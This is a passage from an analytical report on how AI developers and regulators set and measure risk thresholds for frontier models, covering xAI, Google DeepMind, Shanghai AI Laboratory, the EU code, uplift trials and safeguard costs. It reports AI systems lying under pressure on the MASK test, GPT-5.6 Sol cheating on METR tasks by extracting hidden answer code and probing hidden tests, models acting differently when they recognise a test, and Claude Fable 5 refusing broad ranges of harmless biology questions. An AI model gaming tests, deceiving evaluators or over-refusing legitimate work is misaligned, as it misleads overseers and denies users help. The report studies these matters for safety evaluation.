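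In MASK, the tester asks a question in a situation that gives the model an incentive to lie. The tester then finds out separately what the model believes and compares that with its answer. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it.

xAI did not explain why it chose 1 in 20 or 1 in 2. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated the same day as the August framework, gives a dishonesty rate of 43 per cent. A limit of 50 per cent therefore let the current model through with a little room to spare, which suggests that xAI started from what its models could already do and not from an analysis of how much lying is dangerous.

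A model exceeded the limit six days after xAI set it. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) rated the model low-risk, but its dishonesty rate was 71.9 per cent, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025). xAI explained that the model was meant for coding and that few people would use it as a general assistant, but the framework made no exception for coding models.

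| Model | Date | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | MASK |
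| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9% | MASK-Rectified |

Grok 4 Fast also exceeded the limit when it answered without reasoning first. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) does not mention the limit and again concludes that the risk is low. xAI found that adding an instruction to be truthful lowered the rate to 54 per cent, still above the limit, and it released the model without that instruction.

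xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows that the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of all similar questions, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and there is roughly a one-in-four chance that the true rate is above 50 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that the true rate was below 50 per cent, xAI would have needed a score of about 47 per cent or less. In setting the limit, xAI did not specify whether it applied to the measured rate or the true rate.

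The biology and chemistry limit is harder to check, because the model cards don't report an answer rate on that test. The nearest figures are for the filter that screens users' questions. For Grok 4.1, the filter missed 3 per cent of restricted biology questions, but 20 per cent when testers added text designed to get past it. The model itself may refuse a question that the filter misses, so 20 per cent is not the answer rate. The framework also left open whether attacks of this kind counted towards the limit.

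Small changes in how a company runs a test can also move a score across a threshold as low as 5 per cent. xAI disclosed in the Grok 4.1 card that earlier cards had mistakenly reported refusals for English prompts only. With all six languages included, the reasoning version answered 7 per cent of a broad set of harmful requests. The Grok 4 card had given that rate as zero.

### After the pass marks

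xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, no longer includes either pass mark. xAI now reviews "risk tiers" with "appropriate safety margins" and makes its final decision by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It publishes no figure for any tier or margin, although in 2025 it had planned to add more numerical thresholds.

There is little sign that xAI removed the limits to get a particular model released. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refused all the dangerous biology and chemistry questions in two internal tests and that its dishonesty rate was far below 50 per cent, although xAI had changed the grading.

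The card also claims that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge. Nobody outside the company can check this, because the framework gives no scores to compare. On one of the tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 per cent, while expert virologists average 22.1 per cent. If xAI applies a threshold to this test, it must therefore be more than three times the expert average. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4, it used the expert average as its cut-off for what appears to be the same test.

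xAI also changed the words that trigger its stronger safeguards. In 2025 they applied to prompts that posed "a foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of contributing to weapons of mass destruction or large-scale violence. In 2026, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they apply to prompts that "demonstrate intent". A careful attacker who hides the purpose of a question could meet the first description but not the second. In practice xAI seems to be stricter than its new wording, because Grok 4.6 refused about 91 per cent of the most dangerous questions in a set that xAI describes as non-malicious.

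### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind uses numbers for a more limited purpose. It describes its critical capability levels in words and gives each one a set of early warning tests with an alert threshold. The company sets the threshold low enough that a model should not reach the critical level before the next round of tests. When a model reaches the threshold, people assess how close the model is to the critical level. In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version of the policy, which covers more kinds of risk and refines the assessment process.

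At least three Gemini models reached an alert threshold in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind judged that the model was below the critical level and, in response to the alert, planned more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for biological and other unconventional weapons, and the company released it with precautionary safeguards while it continued its assessment. In November, Gemini 3 Pro also reached the cyberattack alert threshold.

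For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind relied on a second, harder set of hacking challenges. The model solved nearly all of the hard tasks in the older set but did not complete any of the new ones from start to finish, so the company concluded that it had not reached the critical level. That is good evidence if the new tasks are about as hard as the attacks the company is worried about, but a model could fail much harder tasks and still be dangerous.

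The result also suggests that the old alert has served its purpose. Once a model solves nearly everything in a set, the set can't distinguish it from its successors, which will presumably all reach the same alert. The threshold that matters is then a score on the harder set, and Google DeepMind has not published what score would count as critical.

Meta presumes a model is dangerous between its easy and hard tests, while Google DeepMind's alert starts an investigation without that presumption. If the closer assessment is inconclusive, Meta's rule keeps the model where it is, but Google DeepMind has to decide what to do.

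### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies two thresholds to 18 models from seven developers. The laboratory, a Chinese research institute, uses the yellow line as an early warning and the red line as the limit of what is tolerable. They divide models into three zones:

- **Green:** routine deployment with continuous monitoring.
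- **Yellow:** stronger safeguards and controlled deployment.
- **Red:** suspension of development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough.

A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to it, so the two are not simply a higher and a lower score on one test. Shanghai AI Laboratory therefore has to decide, for each risk, which test results correspond to each line, and there is no obvious unit for measuring the distance between them. Google DeepMind has a similar difficulty because it pairs a numerical alert with a critical level described in words.

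No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and several reasoning models were in it for deception or for copying themselves to other machines. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory was "unable to rule out the possibility of most models residing in the yellow zone". It said it would need detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment to claim more.

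That is a weaker statement than Anthropic's about Claude Opus 4, because it concerns only the early warning. When it is unclear whether a model has reached even the early-warning line, the sensible response is to treat it as yellow, since an unnecessary assessment does little harm. The laboratory instead left most of the models unclassified on this risk. The models it tested included Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had judged two months earlier to be below its own biological threshold. The two findings are compatible, because the yellow line is meant to be the lower threshold.

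The finding also had no automatic consequences, because the laboratory was testing other developers' models and could not withdraw them. Thirteen of the 18 were open models that anyone could download, so their developers could no longer control how people deployed existing copies either. A yellow line can lead to controlled deployment only if someone applies it before release.

### The EU code and two state laws

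The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks every company that signs its safety chapter to set its own thresholds. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each serious risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, the company may define other acceptance criteria but must justify them. The company then adds a safety margin and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

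Under the code, the margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the tests, incomplete elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that may work less well than expected. These are close to *g* and *σ* in the formula above, with an extra term for safeguards. But the code does not set the size of the margin or an acceptable level of risk, and a company can meet the requirement for "measurable" tiers with a cut-off that others would consider far too high.

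The code has visibly affected how companies organise their policies. METR (2025) drew mainly on the code for an example framework, which includes a determination of whether risks are acceptable and estimated timelines to higher tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and xAI adopted the same four risks in June 2026. xAI took much of its new language about margins and acceptance from the code, in the same revision that removed its published numbers. The code lets companies give regulators a fuller version of their policies than the public sees, so xAI may have set tiers that it has not published. Regulators could hold xAI to those tiers, but outsiders could not examine them as AI Lab Watch examined the pass marks.

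Two American states use words instead of tiers.

| Text | Description of the risk | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Measurable tiers or other criteria, with a safety margin | Go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | A "foreseeable and material risk" of a catastrophe | Publish and follow a policy for assessing and managing the risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | An "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Not release the model |

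California defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition, which xAI quotes in its 2025 framework, requires the model to "materially contribute" to the harm through weapons assistance, unsupervised criminal conduct or escape from human control. The risk must also be "foreseeable", which excludes dangers that nobody could have anticipated, and "material", which excludes trivial ones, but neither word gives a probability. The definition determines which risks a company's policy has to cover, but the company chooses its own thresholds.

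The New York bill put the standard directly on the release. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, so the original wording is mainly useful for comparison. American courts often interpret "unreasonable" with a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in 1947. A person is negligent for leaving out a precaution if its burden *B* is less than the probability *P* of the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the loss *L*:

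$$B < PL.$$

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million. If the harm would be $1 billion, omitting the safeguard is unreasonable once it would reduce the probability of harm by more than 1 percentage point. If the harm would be $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.01 points. The "unreasonable" test, like the cost formula, therefore requires less evidence as the stakes rise, whereas a small probability of an enormous loss might not count as "material". However, a company cannot be sure in advance what a court will consider unreasonable.

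### Thresholds on the probability of harm

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed using numbers more directly, in risk thresholds that limit the harm itself. For example, a company might require that its model raise the probability of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by no more than a set number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold because it sets a limit on risk, and the choice of test follows from that limit. Their main reservation is that nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably.

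A simple calculation shows both the appeal and the difficulty. Let *R* be the largest acceptable yearly increase in the probability of a catastrophe, *A* the number of groups that attempt an attack each year, and *k* the chance that a workable plan leads to catastrophe. If *u* is the increase in the share of groups that obtain a workable plan because of the model, then for small probabilities the company needs

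$$u < \frac{R}{Ak}.$$

If the limit *R* is 1 in 1,000, five groups try each year, and one workable plan in 100 succeeds, the model may raise the share of workable plans by at most 2 percentage points. A company that published this calculation would show how it derived its cut-off, which xAI did not do for its pass marks, and critics could dispute each input separately. But if the estimate of five groups could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the correct cut-off could be anywhere from 0.2 to 20 points. A trial with a few dozen people could not detect an increase of even 2 points.

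Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators should explore setting the risk thresholds, since regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear. If risk estimates become more reliable, risk thresholds could play a larger part in the decisions.

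### Using a number to start a review

The best argument for numerical thresholds is that outsiders could tell when xAI had broken its own rule. If the framework had required models to be "sufficiently honest", AI Lab Watch could only have offered a different opinion about Grok Code Fast 1. But someone else still has to make a company act on a breach, and being found out had no obvious effect on xAI. It released Grok 4 Fast above the limit a few weeks later and kept the limit in its policy for months after that.

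Critics of the pass marks were more concerned about what MASK measures. AI Lab Watch argued that it has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", and that meeting the limit is little evidence of safety. xAI's results give some support to this. Adding one instruction cut the dishonesty rate of Grok 4 Fast with reasoning from 47 to 21 per cent, and xAI suggested in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) that the later improvement may be due to better instruction-following. A score that depends so much on what the model has been told is a poor guide to how it would behave if it had its own reasons to deceive. For a test of AI agents that had no pass mark, the same card reports that Grok 4.20 went along with 30 per cent of the malicious tasks, compared with 14 per cent for Grok 4.

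A fixed target also gives a company a reason to improve the score in whatever way is easiest. xAI trains its models to be honest, but there is no published evidence that it trained them on MASK's questions. The change to the test is a more obvious problem. MASK-Rectified no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is plainly playing a role. This correction is defensible, because playing a role is not lying, but it means the 1.9 per cent for Grok 4.6 cannot be compared with the 43 per cent for Grok 4. On the new version, the rate nearly tripled between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, from 0.67 to 1.9 per cent. Under the old limit of 50 per cent, it could have risen another 26-fold before xAI had to do anything. A developer that changes a test needs to run an old model on the new version and reset the cut-off at the same time.

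These faults do much less harm when a company uses a number to start a review than when it uses one to clear a release. Google DeepMind wastes some time on extra tests if a Gemini model reaches an alert by mistake, whereas xAI could have released something dangerous under its own policy if a Grok model had passed by mistake. In the earlier example of the cost formula, further testing was worthwhile at a probability of about half a per cent, so even a rough measure can be good enough to trigger it. The decision after the review still depends on judgement, but a company can limit its own discretion by writing down, before it runs the harder tests, which results would lead it to hold the model back.

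## Measurement errors and the cost of being wrong in either direction

Even a precise threshold has to be compared with a measurement, and measurements of uplift can be very uncertain. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory, which took place in the summer of 2025, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence.

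Participants got safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers switched off. They included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with extra safeguards a month before.

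The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five people without them (6.6 per cent). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, but this difference was not statistically significant in the full group of participants.

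Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated an uplift of 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models may therefore have made novices somewhat worse at the tasks, or more than twice as good.

### Three rules applied to one estimate

Suppose a policy sets its threshold at twofold uplift, a figure chosen here only for illustration. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the ends of the interval give its centre *μ* and spread *σ*:

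$$\mu = \frac{\ln 0.74 + \ln 2.62}{2} \approx 0.331, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln 2.62 - \ln 0.74}{2 \times 1.96} \approx 0.323.$$

The probability that the uplift is more than twofold is then

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln 2 - \mu}{\sigma}\right) \approx 1 - \Phi(1.12) \approx 0.13,$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The same method gives about 85 per cent for an uplift above 1, which agrees with the 85.5 per cent that Hong and colleagues obtained from their full model. The table applies three standards of evidence to this estimate, with 5 per cent as the cut-off for "cannot be ruled out" and 95 per cent for "demonstrated".

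| Threshold | Probability that uplift is above it | Cannot be ruled out | More likely than not | Demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any uplift at all | 85% | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| 1.5 times | 41% | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 2 times | 13% | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| 2.5 times | 3% | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |

With the threshold at twofold uplift, a developer using "more likely than not" would release the models without extra safeguards, while one using a 5 per cent rule-out standard would have to add them. By the cost-ratio formula, adding them is right if a miss is more than about 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The drafters' choice of threshold can matter as much as their choice of standard. If they had set it at 2.5 times, the models would have passed even the rule-out test.

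The estimated chance of more than twofold uplift doesn't depend much on which of the trial's estimates a developer uses. For the three central tasks together, the pooled model gives an uplift of 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35), which implies about a 7 per cent chance of more than twofold uplift. The raw completion rates give a ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62), which implies about a 6 per cent chance by the same method. Both chances are above 5 per cent and far below 50 per cent.

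The choice of test makes a much bigger difference. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The whole interval is above 2, so this result would cross a twofold threshold under any of the three rules. The two studies are compatible, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. But a policy that refers to "significant uplift" without specifying a task could support either decision.

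### How a trial can miss a real effect

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish the central tasks. The actual rates were so much lower that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. A developer that required this trial to demonstrate the danger would have missed a real doubling about 64 per cent of the time. With a starting success rate of 6.6 per cent, the researchers would have needed roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as they had, to detect a doubling 90 per cent of the time.

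"No significant difference" should therefore change a decision maker's mind very little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the models double the odds of success, and that otherwise they have no effect. If a trial like this reports no significant difference 64 per cent of the time when the effect is real and 95 per cent of the time when it isn't, the probability after that result is

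$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.64}{0.3 \times 0.64 + 0.7 \times 0.95} \approx 0.22.$$

In the full data, a larger share of the model group completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which suggests that the models helped people get further even when they did not finish.

Experts had erred in the opposite direction. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted completion rates of 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them, a ratio of 2.25. A company relying on those forecasts would have concluded that a twofold threshold had been crossed before any laboratory work began. One survey is not enough to show that experts generally overestimate uplift, but it is a reason to be careful with thresholds that rest mainly on their opinion.

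The trial's design also pushes the estimate in both directions. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks. This makes overall success easier than it would be outside the trial, though it doesn't necessarily exaggerate how much the models add. But participants could work on the tasks only during study hours, and had just four hours of training in using the models. The models also dated from mid-2025, so the result could seriously understate what later ones can do. Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

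### Scoring a model that cheats

A measurement can also depend on scoring decisions. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it used intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

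METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column applies a made-up threshold of 40 hours, or one working week.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | A threshold of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Ruled out at the 5 per cent level |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | More likely than not crossed, but not demonstrated |
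| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given | Apparently crossed by a wide margin |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and the highest at nearly seven working weeks.

The right method depends on whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have, which makes a miss more likely, and counting the attempt as a success overstates its ability if it couldn't have, which makes a false alarm more likely. Leaving the attempts out avoids that choice, but it removed all the data from several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. A company worried about a model breaking out of its test environment might also want to count the cheating as evidence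 of ability, because finding and exploiting a flaw in the environment is part of that risk.

METR considered none of the three figures robust, but still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion was probably right, since full automation of AI research is far beyond most of what METR measured. However, forecasts from past trends are least reliable for a model that improves faster than its predecessors, so relying on them makes a miss more likely in the case a threshold is meant to catch.

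METR found the obvious cheating partly reassuring. It suggested that OpenAI could detect worse behaviour too, in part because the company had not trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might simply have learned to evade detection. Testers would then mistake some cheating for honest success, and the measured horizon would be too high.

### Faulty tasks and refused questions

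Test designers also make mistakes. When METR (2026) revised its set of 170 tasks in January, it removed 15 and changed the definition or human time estimate of 53 others, about 40 per cent of the set in total. It also increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. One faulty task among 14 can noticeably change the estimate for a strong model, because such a model completes most of the shorter tasks.

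The direction of the error depends on the fault. If a share *b* of the tasks is impossible because the grading rejects correct answers, a model that could do a share *a* of a sound test will score

$$a(1-b).$$

With 12 per cent of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model scores 88 per cent, so a policy that acts at 90 per cent would never act. If the model has instead seen a share *l* of the answers in training, it will score

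$$l + (1-l)a.$$

If 10 per cent of the answers have leaked, a model that could otherwise do half of the tasks scores 55 per cent, which could cause a false alarm. OpenAI had to rebuild a hacking test for Astra because of such a risk. Adding more tasks of the same quality reduces chance error but not errors of this kind, which also don't show up in a confidence interval. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the industry guide from the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that developers often do too little to check whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

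Refusals can also distort measurements of a model's capabilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an independent testing company, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions it was given, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Both sets can understate what Fable 5 itself can do, so anyone who used them to judge whether it had reached a capability threshold would be more likely to conclude wrongly that it had not.

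The scoring rule can matter even more when a model's job is to identify dangerous material. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on screening biological sequences for hazards. Whether refusals were left out or counted as warnings changed the measured detection rate for dangerous sequences about tenfold. The models refused dangerous sequences more often than harmless ones, so a refusal carries some information, but it doesn't establish that the model recognised the hazard.

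### Weak elicitation

Developers can largely avoid refusals by testing a version of the model with fewer restrictions, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as good practice. They may still fail to get the model's best performance. Attackers can use better prompts and tools, often ones that other people develop soon after release, or combine two models with different strengths. Weak elicitation therefore makes developers more likely to miss a dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for better techniques or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

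The better the elicitation, the more a failed test can rule out. Suppose that before a test there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, that a model without it always fails, and that a model with it fails with probability *m* because the testers did not draw the ability out. After a failure, the chance that the model is dangerous falls below 5 per cent only if

$$\frac{0.3m}{0.3m+0.7} < 0.05, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad m < 0.12.$$

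If testers would miss the ability 30 per cent of the time, their failure to find it lowers the probability that the model has it only to about 11 per cent. To estimate the miss rate, *m*, a developer could take a model known to have some ability, give it to a second team that doesn't know this, and see how often that team fails to find the ability.

What counts as good elicitation is less clear when the threshold concerns help to novices. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded an image, although pictures of cells could have helped them get advice. If real novices would use a model just as badly, testers shouldn't remove that difficulty, because it affects how much uplift the model gives. But a determined attacker might practise for months, and people are becoming more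 used to these tools. Even so, more use alone may not be enough, since Hong and colleagues found that heavier users did not do significantly better at growing cells.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a limitation OpenAI acknowledged for Astra. If a model hides an ability or behaves better than it would in use, the test is more likely to miss a risk.

### What precautions cost

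Since most of these errors can make a dangerous model look safe, developers have good reason to leave a safety margin. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may choose to test more models in depth than necessary, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than running an unneeded test. However, safeguards affect far more people than tests do, and published figures suggest their downsides vary enormously.

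Anthropic's classifiers against weapons misuse now inconvenience the average user very little. According to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version added 23.7 per cent to computing costs and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate for harmless requests. The next version added about 1 per cent to computing costs, and in a month of use it refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. It screens everything with a detector that needs little computation and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more, so a false alarm from the first detector uses some extra computation but doesn't interrupt the user.

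Safeguards that cause smaller losses when used unnecessarily justify acting on weaker evidence. If better engineering reduces the loss from a false alarm to an eighth, and the loss from a miss stays the same, a 5 per cent cut-off falls to about 0.7 per cent. A developer that keeps the same cut-off while its safeguards improve will therefore become too slow to use them.

If dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 0.05 per cent of the rest. Out of 10 million requests, it stops 95 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. The classifier is still worthwhile if stopping one dangerous request does more good than about 53 wrongful refusals do harm, which seems easy to accept for biological weapons.

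False alarms affect specialists much more than other users. In tests of Anthropic's first classifiers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent on general chemistry questions and 26 per cent on expert-level ones. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI expects its restrictions on cyber requests to affect "a very small portion" of traffic. Its *Cybersecurity checks* makes a similar prediction for newer models but warns that the checks may flag legitimate defensive work. Checks that affect little traffic overall can still interrupt much of one profession's work. For example, if security researchers send 1 per cent of all requests and the checks interrupt 30 per cent of theirs, only 0.3 per cent of traffic is affected.

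Claude Fable 5 is an extreme case. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knowingly launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. A classifier sent these requests, many of them almost certainly harmless, to a less capable model. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. The broad block let most customers use Fable 5 straight away, but left biologists and patients with questions about their symptoms with the less capable model.

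In August, Anthropic narrowed the block, and in its tests about 85 per cent fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Anthropic still diverted professional questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. A better classifier can only partly solve this, because some beneficial work requires the same steps as harmful work. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. Anthropic has since set up an access programme for biology with the US government. It also reports that its newest cyber safeguards block 60 per cent fewer harmless requests, though part of that drop comes from letting users look for software flaws, not from better detection.

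False alarms and misses trade off only when the detector's quality stays the same. *BioFirewall* reports screening tests in which Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83 per cent of toxin sequences and 38 per cent of harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 per cent and 7 per cent. The difference on toxins is small enough to be chance, but the difference on harmless sequences is not, so Sonnet 5 made many more false alarms without clearly catching more toxins.

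The burdens of delay and monitoring are harder to estimate. OpenAI reported in August that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The delays included the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI gave no figure for the cost. Its monitoring overhead of about a fifth is additional. OpenAI also warned that its checks on Astra might pause customers' long tasks that had no direct connection to cybersecurity. Without an estimate of the losses from these delays and interruptions, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's cut-off reflects the harm from errors in either direction or only how much disruption the company was willing to accept.

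### Error rates in drug approval

Drug regulators also have to act on imperfect tests, so they can approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used US data on the burden of disease to compare the harm from these two errors and looked for the approval rule with the lowest expected harm.

The usual rule for a trial allows a 2.5 per cent chance of approving an ineffective drug. In an earlier version of the paper, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated that the best figure for pancreatic cancer was 27.9 per cent, because patients with a deadly disease and no treatment lose a great deal if regulators reject a drug that works. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they found that 2.5 per cent was too permissive. A developer that applies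 one evidential standard to biology, cyberattacks and AI research could likewise be too strict in one area and too lax in another.

The method carries over to AI thresholds in principle. Suppose models below a threshold have test scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and models above it have scores with a mean of *d* and the same spread. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that a model is above the threshold, and let *F* and *M* be the costs of a false alarm and a miss. The developer minimises the expected cost by acting on any score above

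$$x = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{(1-p)F}{pM}.$$

The table gives the resulting error rates for a *p* of 30 per cent.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Separation *d* | Safe models that set off a false alarm | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 8% | 28% |
| 19 times | 2 | 52% | 2% |
| 19 times | 4 | 7% | 0.6% |

If a miss is much worse than a false alarm and the test is mediocre, the best rule stops more than half of all safe models. A high rate of false alarms therefore does not show that the standard is too strict. A test that better separates safe models from dangerous ones reduces both kinds of error, so a developer that wants fewer false alarms has good reason to improve its tests before it loosens its standard.

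Ordinary uplift trials reverse the burden of proof used in drug approval. Both kinds of trial start from the assumption of no effect, but a drug company has to disprove that assumption to win approval, whereas a model is cleared if the assumption stands. A small or badly designed uplift trial therefore tends to favour release. To match drug approval, testers would start by assuming that uplift is at least twofold and clear the model only if the data exclude this. The models tested by Hong and colleagues would not have met this standard, even though the trial found no significant difference.

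The cost figures are also much weaker for AI. Health statisticians can estimate how many years of life a disease takes, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted catastrophes. A developer could still publish the cost ratio it assumes. Even a range as wide as 10 to 100 would imply a cut-off between about 1 and 9 per cent, which rules out "more likely than not" as the threshold.

### Whether past designations were right

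No AI developer appears to have published how often its past designations turned out to be correct. The closest example is Astra, where further tests confirmed the doubt that OpenAI had announced in August. Anthropic never published a similar resolution for Claude Opus 4. The nearest case to a miss, reported by Constantin, is OpenAI's failure to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face. That error came before any threshold finding, but it came from the same kind of underestimate.

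These few cases can't provide an error rate, partly because companies are more likely to run further tests on models that worry them. If a company clears a dangerous model, nobody may find out unless someone misuses it. If a company adds safeguards and no harm follows, either the safeguards worked or the model was never dangerous.

Evidence from real use is often ambiguous too. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic identified about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity over 30 days. The people in the cases Anthropic described were working scientists, and the company couldn't be certain whether any of them intended harm, so it doesn't know how many of the efforts it identified were false positives.

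Developers could learn more by retesting old models, including those they had cleared, with newer tools. OpenAI has run similar retrospective tests on safeguards and reported that it believes the protections on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. A record of capability findings would take years to become informative, because each company releases only a few frontier models a year. A developer that retested ten cleared models and found no mistakes could still be wrong in as many as 26 per cent of its decisions to clear a model, by the zero-count calculation used for Anthropic's staff survey.

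## How uncertainty reaches the people who decide

The people who decide whether to release a model rarely run the tests themselves. They rely on reports, recommendations or briefings, and staff can leave out some of the uncertainty each time they condense the evidence for the next reader. If testers put the chance of a danger at 20 per cent but a briefing describes it as "very low", a chief executive could apply a 5 per cent cut-off faithfully and still make the wrong decision.

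### Who receives what

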